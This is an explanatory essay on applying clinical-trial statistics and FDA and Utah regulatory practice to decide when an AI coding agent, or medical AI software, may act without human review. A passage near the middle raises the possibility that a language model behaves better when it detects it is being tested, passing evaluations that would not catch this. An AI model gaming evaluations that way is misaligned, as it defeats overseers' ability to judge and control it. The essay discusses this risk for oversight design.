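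Stopping early for futility can't cause a false pass, so it doesn't use up any of the allowed error rate. It even prevents some false passes, so designers may be tempted to relax the threshold for success. The relaxed threshold is valid only if researchers always stop when the futility rule requires it, and people who have put years into a drug may not want to. The FDA's draft generally recommends futility rules that researchers can override without harming the rest of the trial, which means keeping the original threshold. Another reason it gives is that the decision to stop often depends on other things, such as side effects. A company testing an agent should probably also let people continue a disappointing trial, as long as the agent still has to meet the original threshold.

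### Looking after every task

A software team can see its agent's record at any moment and is unlikely to wait for a scheduled analysis. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes a test for people who check the results after every observation. Wald developed it during the Second World War for the US military, which wanted to inspect munitions without using up more than necessary.

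Wald's test compares two hypotheses by tracking the ratio of how likely the results are under each. For the coding agent, the hypotheses are that it is good, with one fault in 10,000 tasks, or bad, with one in 1,000. The ratio starts at 1. Each clean task multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, a rise of about 0.09%, because clean tasks are slightly more likely from a good agent. Each fault divides it by ten, because faults are ten times as likely from a bad one. The company grants the permission if the ratio reaches 18 and refuses it if the ratio falls to about 0.105, which keeps false passes to about 5% and false fails to about 10%. An agent with a clean record passes after about 3,200 tasks, and each fault adds about 2,560 more. If two faults occur within the first 2,600 tasks, the trial ends and the company refuses the permission.

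The modern successors of Wald's test are called anytime-valid because they stay correct however often people check the results and whenever they decide to stop. The ratio can be understood as the fortune of a gambler who starts with one dollar, bets at fair odds against the claim that the agent is bad, and reinvests the winnings after every task. If the agent is bad, the gambler has no advantage, and by a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939, the chance that the fortune ever reaches $20 is at most one in 20. So a company that waits for a ratio of 20 can drop the lower limit, the schedule and the end date, and still keep the chance of a false pass to at most 5%. *Peeking at A/B Tests* (Johari and colleagues, 2017) adapted such methods for companies that compare two versions of a website and check the results whenever they like.

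With a limit of 20, a clean agent needs 3,327 tasks, only 11% more than in the fixed test. A good agent needs about 4,500 on average and will always pass eventually. The extra tasks are a small burden for a team that can't resist checking results before the test ends.

The weakness of the open-ended test is that it also gives mediocre agents unlimited time to pass. An agent that causes one fault in 2,000 merges would cost the company money, but it has about a 51% chance of eventually passing, compared with 22% in the fixed test with no faults allowed. Anytime-valid methods correct only for repeated looks at the data, so if the company wants to keep such agents out, it has to test against a stricter failure rate or set an end date.

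### Raising the dose step by step

The trials described so far end in a single decision, but autonomy usually grows in steps. The closest medical match is the dose-escalation trial, in which researchers giving a new drug to people for the first time start with a small dose and raise it only after an acceptable safety record at the previous dose. A company could expand an agent's permissions in the same way, from one repository to ten and then to all.

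The traditional method in cancer research is the 3+3 rule. Three patients receive a dose. If none of them has a serious side effect, the next three receive a higher one. If one does, three more receive the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of the new patients has a serious side effect. If two or more patients are harmed at any dose, the researchers stop raising it and usually settle on the dose below. For a dose that harms a share p of patients, the chance of moving up is

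(1 − p)³ + 3p(1 − p)² × (1 − p)³.

If a dose harms 30% of patients, there is a 34.3% chance that none of the first three patients is harmed, and a 15.1% chance that one of them is harmed but none of the next three is. The researchers raise the dose in either case, so they raise it 49% of the time.

| Share of patients the dose harms | Chance that the 3+3 rule raises it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 71% |
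| 30% | 49% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 50% | 17% |

Researchers fix this rule in advance, and anyone can check that they followed it. But its groups are so small that it stops a dose that seriously harms 30% of patients only slightly more than half the time. By the clean-trial formula, reducing the chance of failing to stop such a dose to 5% would require nine patients with no serious side effects, and a dose that seriously harms only 10% of patients would then fail 61% of the time.

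The rule is less risky over a whole trial than at a single step. If the next dose harms 40% of patients, the chance of getting past both is only about 15%. But the second step corrects the first error by exposing more people to a worse dose. False fails also accumulate. A drug with five dose levels that each harm 10% of patients has only a 61% chance of getting through all five. Anyone who builds a ladder of permissions should calculate the chance of each error for the whole ladder as well as for each rung.

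*Continual Reassessment Method* (O'Quigley, Pepe and Fisher, 1990) proposed choosing each dose using all the evidence so far, instead of only the results from the latest three or six patients. Researchers choose a target rate of harm, such as 30% of patients, and write down a model of how that rate rises with the dose. After each patient or small group, they update the model and give the next patients the dose whose estimated rate is closest to the target.

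In a simplified example, researchers are testing three doses and consider three possibilities equally likely before the trial: the low, middle and top doses harm 5%, 10% and 20% of patients respectively; or 10%, 20% and 35%; or 20%, 40% and 60%. They give the middle dose to three patients. If none is harmed, the first possibility becomes more likely and the estimated rate of harm at the top dose is 31%, so they move up to it. If one is harmed, the estimates are 26% for the middle dose and 42% for the top dose, so they stay at the middle dose.

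In simulations, the continual reassessment method generally finds the right dose more often than the 3+3 rule and treats fewer patients at doses too low to help them, but researchers were slow to adopt it. *Translation of Innovative Designs Into Phase I Trials* (Rogatko and colleagues, 2007) found that only 20 of 1,235 cancer trials had used a model-based design of this kind. A doctor can apply the 3+3 rule without a computer and see at once whether a colleague has broken it, whereas the newer method depends on a model that few clinicians could check. A company choosing a rule for its agent must also weigh accuracy against ease of checking, and if outsiders have to trust the result, the simpler rule may be worth some loss of accuracy.

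The time between steps matters as well as their size. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in monkeys. All six became critically ill, and the doctors had dosed the others too soon to learn from the first man's reaction. Doctors testing risky new drugs now usually treat one person first and wait. An AI agent's faults can also take weeks to appear, so a team that expands its permissions every few days may reach the highest level it had planned before the first serious fault appears.

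### What researchers write down and who sees the results

The FDA's draft covers only changes that the researchers plan before the trial begins. The plan should state the number and timing of interim analyses, what the researchers may change, the rule for changing it, the statistical methods, and how they will keep the results confidential. They may, for example, plan to enlarge the trial, drop one of two doses, or concentrate on the patients who seem to benefit most. Each option needs its own statistical correction. If researchers enlarge a trial because of how the drug seems to be doing and then analyse it as though they had planned that size from the start, the chance of a false positive can more than double.

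The draft gives researchers some room to depart from the rule. It calls for an "anticipated" rule and generally prefers statistical methods that remain valid if researchers don't follow it exactly. Its example is a trial that will continue with the more effective of two doses. Halfway through, the two look equally effective, but the higher one has an unexpected side effect. Following the rule strictly would be foolish, so the plan should state that departures are possible and which considerations could lead to one. If the statistical methods are valid only when researchers follow the rule exactly, the plan has to state that as well.

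Under the draft, an independent data monitoring committee (IDMC) should review the interim results and apply the rule, rather than the people running the trial. Its members come from outside the company and have no conflicts of interest. The company, the doctors and the patients should not see how the groups compare until the trial ends. If doctors hear that a drug is doing badly, they may recruit fewer patients, or different ones, and no statistical method can correct for that afterwards. The draft strongly recommends this secrecy even when everyone knows which patients are taking the drug.

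Even a permitted change can reveal a trial's results. If the size of the trial depends on how well the drug is doing, anyone who knows the rule and learns the new size can infer the result. The draft suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, keeping the details of the rule in a confidential document, and telling hospitals only that recruitment hasn't finished.

A software team could easily have the same problem. If engineers know the agent has had its one permitted fault and needs 500 more clean tasks, those who want it to pass may give it easier work or call the next fault minor, and those who don't may do the reverse. A company could ask somebody outside the team to keep the count and tell the engineers only whether to continue or stop, although independence from the whole company is harder to arrange. Reviewers will notice some of the faults, but they don't need to know the total or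 how far it is from the threshold.

### The state of the guideline and industry's objections

E20 still appears to be a draft at the end of 2026. The FDA labels its copy "Not for implementation". The only guideline finalized at the ICH's June 2026 meeting was an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026). The November announcement covered in RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* was about a guideline on how long drugs keep.

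Drug companies broadly welcomed the draft but disliked having to defend every adaptive trial. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) received 22 sets of comments, according to *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026). In EMA's *Overview of comments received* (2026), EFPIA, the European industry federation, argues that trials without interim analyses also have risks, since researchers may learn only at the end that they should have stopped long before. It thinks companies should often have to justify leaving out interim analyses instead. It also objects to extra simulations and paperwork for familiar designs, such as trials with a few planned looks. Eglovitch reports a similar complaint from a group of industry statisticians. ACRO, which represents contract research companies, said that small companies would struggle to compare many candidate designs.

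EFPIA has a point about familiar designs. Statisticians have understood O'Brien and Fleming's boundary since 1979, so a company that uses it shouldn't need to prove again that it works.

EFPIA's objection to the word "anticipated" bears more directly on advance commitments, and here the industry is, unusually, asking for stricter rules. EFPIA says the word makes it unclear whether a trial has a fixed design or only a range of options, and it warns against giving the monitoring committee a routine role in deciding whether a rule applies. It adds that statistical methods that allow for any departure from the plan may be so conservative that they cancel the savings from adapting. But EFPIA also asks whether companies may simply acknowledge that unforeseen safety problems could change the plan, and deal with them if they occur. Both requests are reasonable, but they conflict. One compromise is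 to allow unplanned departures from the rule only towards caution. An unexpected danger could then stop an agent from gaining autonomy, but nobody could make an unplanned exception to help it pass.

### Where an AI agent differs from a drug

The statistics apply to an AI agent only to the extent that it stays the same throughout the evaluation, as a drug does in a trial. Because a drug's formula doesn't change, researchers can combine the results from before and after an interim analysis. If a developer replaces the model behind an agent halfway through, the new version can pass a valid stopping boundary because of the old version's results. The safest rule is to restart the count with each new version. If that is impractical, the team can run both versions on the same tasks and compare them directly. Doctors cannot compare two treatments this way, because no patient can be treated twice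 from the same starting point.

Trials also define who may take part and assign patients to treatments at random, whereas engineers choose an agent's tasks and, as with the database migrations, may choose differently once it can merge changes without review. A company could get some of the benefit of random assignment by sending a random half of the eligible changes to a reviewer and merging the rest without one. If it checked both halves equally carefully some weeks later, it would learn whether review made any difference for those changes, but little about the kinds of change it had left out.

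Dose escalation also assumes that a higher dose is more of the same thing. If 10 milligrams make patients slightly ill, 20 will probably make them worse, so the continual reassessment method can use results at one dose to estimate the effects of others. Letting an agent merge code in ten similar repositories instead of one resembles raising a dose. But more autonomy often means a different kind of action, and moving an agent from merging code to managing passwords is more like starting a new drug. If an agent has merged 5,000 changes without a fault but had no access to customer data, its record is no evidence of how it would handle that data.

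Finally, unlike a drug, a language model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave better than it would otherwise. Researchers hide who is taking what because patients and doctors can respond to knowing, but the drug itself acts the same either way. An agent that reliably behaved better when tested could pass a test of any length, and neither O'Brien and Fleming's boundary nor Wald's ratio would detect it, because both assume that the agent fails as often in the trial as it will afterwards.

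## FDA change control plans: approving future changes in advance

Makers can improve medical software after it goes on sale. For example, a program that looks for strokes in brain scans may get better when trained on scans from more hospitals. But in the United States, a maker generally must submit a new application to the FDA for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. For years the FDA therefore authorised only "locked" software, which stays the same until the maker applies again.

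The FDA reviews a device's predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes and the tests each must pass, together with the device itself. Updates that follow the plan need no new application, so patients can get a better version without waiting for another review. Reviewing the changes in advance also makes it less likely that doctors will end up using a device quite unlike the one the FDA examined.

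Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a maker can't get a device authorised by promising to fix it later. The FDA may set performance requirements for the changes and require the maker to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended.

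Section 515C also limits how far changes can spread from one product to another. Many makers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, called the predicate. If the predicate has changed under a plan, the maker of a new device must compare it with the version the FDA reviewed, not with later ones. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly worse than an update that was itself slightly worse than the original. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later application.

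The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It replaced a December 2024 version that set out the policy in detail. The revision removed references to Biden-era AI policy, according to *RA/QA News Roll* (2025) by The FDA Group, a private consultancy. It still includes worked examples and a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application, as Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). The guidance is not legally binding, and officials called plans "fully optional" in the FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025).

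### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the changes the maker intends to make. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. A maker might plan to retrain the software on more data from the same kinds of patients, make it work with additional scanners, or improve it for a group of patients who were scarce in the original data. The description also specifies how often the maker expects to update the software and whether every hospital will get the same version.

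The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change. It has four components:

- Data management covers how the maker will collect and label new data. The developers must not have access to the test data while they are training the software.
- Retraining covers which parts of the software may change and what triggers a new round, such as a certain amount of new data or a shift in the kinds of patients.
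- Performance evaluation covers the study design, the measures, the statistical tests and the acceptance criteria, which are the results an update must achieve before release.
- Update procedures cover how the maker will install the new version, tell users about it and monitor it afterwards. The FDA also asks whether the maker has criteria for returning to an earlier version.

The plan needs to show how these four components apply to each planned change. The FDA suggests a table that matches every change to its methods, so that a reviewer can spot any change that has no test.

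The third part, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and describes how the maker will reduce the risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. For example, software might still detect faint lesions if the maker either adapts it to a cheaper camera or retrains it to work faster, but miss them if the maker does both.

### From plan to released update

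One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that monitors readings such as heart activity, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a bedside monitor, and sounds an alarm when it detects that a patient is becoming unstable. The maker wants to retrain it on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the false-alarm rate must fall significantly, and sensitivity, the share of real episodes the software detects, must stay within a stated margin of the original device's.

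The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the margin is 2 percentage points. The maker runs both versions on the same recordings of 620 real episodes, and they disagree on about 4% of them. To keep the chance of a false pass at 5%, the test allows the update to miss at most four more episodes than the original. An equally sensitive update would pass about 80% of the time. With a 1-point margin, the maker would need about 2,500 episodes for the same chance of passing. A maker therefore has a strong incentive to propose a wide margin, and the FDA has to judge whether that margin is medically acceptable before either has seen a result.

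In the FDA's example, the update passes. The maker revises the labelling to show the new performance, tells users, records the change in its quality system and releases the update without needing a new application.

The FDA then considers a case where retraining leaves the false-alarm rate and sensitivity unchanged, but the maker notices that the software can now predict instability before it begins. To advertise this, the maker must submit a new application, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. This is strict, but if makers could promote whatever turned out well, they would be choosing the test after seeing the results.

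One update made under a change control plan was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original. (Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly clears.) Before release, the maker also had to check that the update was not materially worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients.

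### When an update misses its criteria

The protocol should commit the maker to recording the failure and not releasing the change. The one exception is that the maker may run the test again if it investigates and finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. That is reasonable if, say, a faulty disk corrupted the test images. But the maker carries out the investigation itself, and people who have spent a year on an update will be inclined to find a cause that allows them to retest it.

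Presumably the maker can also retrain the software and test a new candidate. If each candidate is just bad enough to deserve rejection and has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten will pass. An error budget like those in adaptive trials would limit that chance, but the FDA doesn't prescribe one. It does ask makers who plan to reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it.

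A maker also has to follow the agreed method, even if the result looks good. In another of the FDA's examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for a particular group of patients, as its plan allows. But it can't obtain the reference standard (the agreed source of correct answers) named in the protocol, and because it uses a different one, it needs a new application. Selling a device that departs from its plan would generally break the law, and the FDA can respond by seizing the product or seeking a court order.

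A maker generally needs a new application to amend the plan too, so it can't lower an acceptance criterion on its own after a disappointing test. But the FDA doesn't intend to review updates again once a maker has released them in accordance with its plan. That saves both sides work and means that usually only the maker judges whether an update passed.

### How approved updates can make a device worse

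Requiring each update to be "not much worse" than the last version doesn't prevent a large decline over several updates. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. A new drug proves nearly as good as the standard treatment and replaces it, the next proves nearly as good as that one, and after several rounds the standard treatment may be considerably worse than the original.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the problem for medical software. In their simulations an update is acceptable if its sensitivity and specificity are each no more than 5 percentage points worse than before, and at least one of them is better. They compared six policies for deciding which updates to approve:

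- Fixed keeps the original version for ever.
- Blind approves everything.
- Baseline tests each update against the original version.
- Reset tests each update against the latest approved version.
- BAC, short for bad approval count, tests each update against every version approved so far. It also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 over a moving window of 15 rounds.
- BABR, which stands for bad approval and benchmark ratios, makes the same comparisons but permits more testing after the maker has proved a real improvement.

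In the first simulation, the proposed updates gradually get worse. Each update lowers one measure by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the measure that falls alternates. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates lower both measures by 1.25 points. In the second simulation, the updates improve for 15 rounds, then alternate between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. In the third, every update is 4 points better than the approved version on both measures, so the main danger is delaying the updates.

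| Policy | Final sensitivity, slow decline | Final sensitivity, rises and falls | Average sensitivity, large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

Under Reset, the device in the first simulation went through about nine updates and lost more than 7 points of sensitivity and nearly 7 of specificity. Baseline prevented this decline because the original version remained the standard. But Baseline did badly in the second simulation, where the original was poor and the device had improved a lot. An update could be much worse than the current version and still beat the original, so Baseline approved about 42 updates, good and bad.

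BAC and BABR avoided both problems by comparing each update with all earlier approved versions. They test the update against the oldest version first and stop as soon as it fails. Each new series of tests uses some of the allowance for bad approvals, and the maker gets that allowance back when the series leaves the 15-round window. BABR adds to the allowance only when a version is demonstrably better than the last proven improvement. If it rewarded every approval, a maker could earn more allowance by switching between two nearly identical versions.

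The stricter policies took longer to approve good updates. When large improvements were available, this delay made average sensitivity about 2 points lower under BAC than under Reset. That loss seems small compared with the loss from refusing all updates. In another simulation, where the maker simply retrained the software as data accumulated, the original version stayed at 57% sensitivity, while all the policies that allowed updates reached about 95%.

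These results depend on patients staying much the same over time. When Feng and colleagues varied which of two versions was better from one period to the next, BAC approved updates that had looked better only temporarily. The device's final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for the version that never changed. Feng and colleagues also acknowledge that BAC and BABR can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. They suggest that experts could carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy.

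The FDA recommends comparing an updated device with both the original and the latest version. Using both comparisons is better than using either alone, but it can still miss a decline that follows an improvement. Suppose a device starts at 70% sensitivity and improves to 80%, and the permitted margin is 5 points. Seven updates, each 2 points worse than the last, would bring it down to 66%, yet none would be more than 5 points below either the original or the version before it. If each update were also compared with the best earlier version, the third would fail, because its 74% is 6 points below the best. The FDA's list of questions for makers refers more broadly to "previously validated versions", so a careful maker would probably include the best one.

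The company with the coding agent could make the same mistake. If it replaces its model every three months and accepts any new model whose failure rate is at most 10% higher than the last one's, the rate could nearly double after seven replacements, in less than two years. The company should set the failure rate that originally justified the permission as a fixed limit, and also compare each new model with the best one it has used.

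### How many devices have plans, and what the public can see

Few makers have used the option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4%) had a plan, and the first dated from the third quarter of 2023, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

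*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports a higher share for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two teams may have counted differently, because if both counts are right, 2024 accounts for most of the plans in the three-year study but only about a fifth of its devices. By either count, at least five in six devices have no plan.

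Dabek and colleagues see a missed opportunity to improve devices and think unidentified barriers must be holding makers back. One barrier may be that a plan requires a maker to predict its own improvements. A company can easily describe retraining on more scans, but it can't describe a method nobody has invented yet.

The public can see only part of what the FDA has agreed to. Among devices with plans, 90% had a public list of modifications, 83% reported a modification protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. The FDA recommends that public summaries also include the performance requirements for updates, but makers may leave out trade secrets. If a summary mentions a protocol but omits its acceptance criteria, outsiders can learn that a threshold exists but not whether a poor update could meet it.

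Among makers that described how they would tell users about an update, 70% planned to change the labelling or instructions and 30% planned to contact users directly. A doctor who has used a device for two years may not reread the instructions, and could easily miss that it now performs differently.

The FDA's policy has changed little since August 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (June 2026) cites that month's guidance as final. The agency has asked for public comment on how to monitor AI devices once they are in use, according to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring* (2025). Better monitoring would help with the weakness in Feng and colleagues' results, since a test before release can't detect later changes in patients.

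Regulators outside the United States have also accepted the basic idea. In 2023 the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published five joint principles for change control plans, including that the plans should be narrow in scope and based on evidence. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. If the provider specified a change in advance and the initial assessment covered it, the change does not count as a substantial modification and so doesn't require a new assessment under the Act.

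### Could a plan reduce human review?

The changes in a plan must keep the device within its intended use, or general purpose. The FDA thinks they should generally also keep the device within its indications for use, meaning the conditions and patients it is for, because most changes to the indications are hard to assess in advance. The agency allows some exceptions, such as specifying that the device may work with an additional component.

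The guidance has no explicit rule about changes that reduce human review of a device's output. The closest example is software that analyses images of skin lesions to help a primary care provider make a diagnosis. The maker wants to release a version that patients use themselves, which would advise them to see a dermatologist if a lesion looked suspicious. The FDA would require a new application because this version brings "many new, unconsidered risks" that the plan does not address. The example shows only that a maker can't make this change if the plan omits it. But the plan probably couldn't have included it either, because advising patients is a different use from helping a professional make a diagnosis.

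Another of the FDA's examples, software that checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, shows why removing the reviewer is different from improving the software. The software moves suspicious images to the front of the queue, and a radiologist still reads the others. If it misses a misplaced tube, the radiologist finds it later. If the hospital stopped reading the images that the software hadn't flagged, the same miss could leave the tube in the wrong place until the patient became ill. A sensitivity of 90% might be useful for ordering the queue but unacceptable for replacing the radiologist, so an acceptance criterion written for the first use can't justify the second.

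A plan can allow improvements to a device that already acts alone. In the FDA's ultrasound example, software adjusts the scanner's settings during an examination without waiting for approval, and the plan lets the maker improve its detection of abnormalities. But the original authorisation already covered the automatic adjustments. Similarly, the first authorised autonomous diagnostic device, in 2018, got permission to work without a specialist through its own application.

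The FDA is also willing to consider plans in which software retrains and updates itself, and it suggests that makers set firm limits on how much these updates can change the software. Such a plan might let updates proceed without a person approving each one, though it probably couldn't remove a doctor's review of each diagnosis.

Human review can still decline without any change to the intended use. If an update halves the false alarms in intensive care, nurses may come to rely on the alarms to flag problems and check patients less often. The device would then have more influence over care than when the FDA assessed it, even though the maker followed its plan. Monitoring only the software's accuracy would not reveal this.

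For the coding agent, such a plan could cover a new version of the underlying model or a move to another repository with similar code, if the change passed the agreed tests. Merging without an engineer's approval would need a separate decision. Because the FDA's rules don't bind the company, it can still set a permission threshold for that step in advance. But it would have to count the faults that engineers caught during review, because those would reach customers without it.

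## Regulators' preset conditions for letting AI systems act alone

A change control plan lets a manufacturer improve a device but probably couldn't be used to remove the professional who checks its results. Regulators have sometimes allowed systems to work without that check through separate decisions, with conditions set in advance. The FDA set an accuracy standard for an eye test, Utah required doctors to review a set number of prescription renewals, and California requires driverless cars to complete a set number of test miles.

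### An eye test without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, which is called diabetic retinopathy. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR is software used in primary care offices that examines photographs of the retina and reports within seconds whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see a specialist. In April 2018 the FDA authorised it to give that result without a clinician interpreting the images, the first such authorisation in any field of medicine. It is authorised to detect only diabetic retinopathy, and only in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with it.

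The evidence came from a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care practices, described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). The maker, IDx, paid for the trial, and the FDA advised on its design and statistics. Staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. A reading centre in Wisconsin graded separate, more detailed images of the same eyes without seeing the software's output. An outside firm locked the software and kept the results from IDx until the trial ended, and there were no interim analyses.

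Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had the disease, and the software detected it in 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the preset thresholds of 85% and 82.5%.

But the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not show that the true sensitivity was above 85%. To succeed, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, with at most a 2.5% chance of error on each. The higher figures were the performance the planners hoped to confirm. Abràmoff and colleagues also link them to regulatory requirements, so the FDA may have expected the point estimates (the best single estimates) to reach them, but the formal test compared the confidence bounds with the lower pair.

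The choice of rule matters a great deal with only 198 diseased patients. The table shows three possible rules applied to a sample of that size, using a simple binomial calculation.

| Rule for sensitivity | Cases the software must find | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 80% | If it is 85% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bound above 75% (the formal test) | 161 | 36% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
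| Point estimate above 85% | 169 | 3% | 49% | Over 98% |
| Confidence bound above 85% | 179 | Under 0.1% | 2% | 48% |

With 173 cases found, IDx-DR passes under the first two rules and fails under the third. A device that found 161 cases, or 81%, would still have met the trial's definition of success on sensitivity. That standard is lower than a reader would expect from "85%", but a device with a true sensitivity of 90% would have failed the strictest rule about half the time.

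A sensitivity floor of 75% was also defensible given the care patients would otherwise receive. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard. Many of the patients were not seeing an ophthalmologist.

Forty patients had no complete grade from the reading centre. If the software had been wrong about every one of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%. That sensitivity would have fallen short of the hoped-for 85%, but the software would still have passed the formal test because the lower bound was above the floor.

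Testing the software where people would use it also made a large difference. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory set of images, about 10 percentage points higher than in the trial. This was partly because the trial's Wisconsin graders had better photographs that covered more of the retina, while the laboratory graders had only the images given to the software.

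Autonomous diagnosis has since spread, largely through further trials. IDx-DR is now called LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*). Its maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have it and accepts contractual liability for its results (*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*). The FDA cleared a rival, EyeArt, in 2020. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of another system, AEYE-DS, in more than 1,200 patients.

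In 2023, the maker of IDx-DR ran a new trial at eight practices to test an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera. The camera takes one picture of each eye instead of two and covers less of the retina, so the earlier result could not be assumed to hold. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the trial as preregistered, although the public registration is dated 29 March and the first patients enrolled on 3 March. The FDA had advised on the endpoints, but the late registration gives outsiders slightly weaker proof that the maker set them before enrollment began.

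### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can agree to relax state rules for an AI product for a limited period while it studies the results. One of its agreements covers software from Doctronic, a health technology company, that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The software asks patients about their symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and passes difficult cases to a doctor. It may renew 191 permitted drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners, but may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance.

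The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties signed it in October 2025, and the pilot began in January 2026. Doctronic proposed the phases, and the state wrote them into the contract:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
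- For the next 1,000 patients, the software sends renewals itself and doctors review every decision afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The contract requires doctors to review renewals for 250 patients in total, whereas Medical Economics (2026) reported that they would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The contract's drug list uses at least nine classes, so the reported rule would have required at least 2,250 reviews. Dividing 250 patients evenly among nine classes would give each class about 28. The actual split will be uneven, so the software could start renewing blood thinners alone after doctors had checked only a handful of those renewals.

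The contract requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the software, how often the software approves a request, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. It calls these measures benchmarks but sets no value for any of them.

Utah did set numerical thresholds in a later agreement with Legion, whose software renews psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the software and doctors to agree on more than 98% of the first 250 requests (at most four disagreements) and more than 99% of the next 1,000 (at most nine). Legion must pass the first test to move forward, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

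Doctronic's results from its first five months would not have met Legion's limit of four disagreements in a batch of 250. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time. In a batch of 250, 91% agreement would mean 22 or 23 disagreements, and 97% would mean seven or eight. The programmes differ, since Doctronic handles many more conditions, but the comparison shows that a plausible system could fail Legion's test.

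If a test required, say, 95%, whether the software passed would depend on which figure was used, 91% or 97%. The higher figure also favors the software, because only the disagreements went to a second doctor. Second doctors would probably have questioned some of the agreed renewals too.

Neither figure measures how often the software escalates a request that needs a doctor. At these rates, it would recommend renewal for 720 of 1,000 requests, and the first doctor would question about 65 of those renewals. It would escalate the other 280, and doctors would consider about 193 of those escalations appropriate and 87 overcautious. The software would therefore escalate 193 of the 258 requests that the first doctor would not simply have renewed, or 75%. That share rises to about 90% if the second opinion settles the questioned renewals. The real risk may be much smaller than these shares suggest,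 because a doctor who asks for another test has not found the renewal dangerous. But the share of such requests escalated is the equivalent of the eye test's sensitivity, and the software can meet a requirement for overall agreement even when that share is low.

The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. If the software failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewing doctor might have no way to know. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, discussed whether to require access to the health records held by the patient's usual doctor, which would let both the software and its reviewers check the patient's answers.

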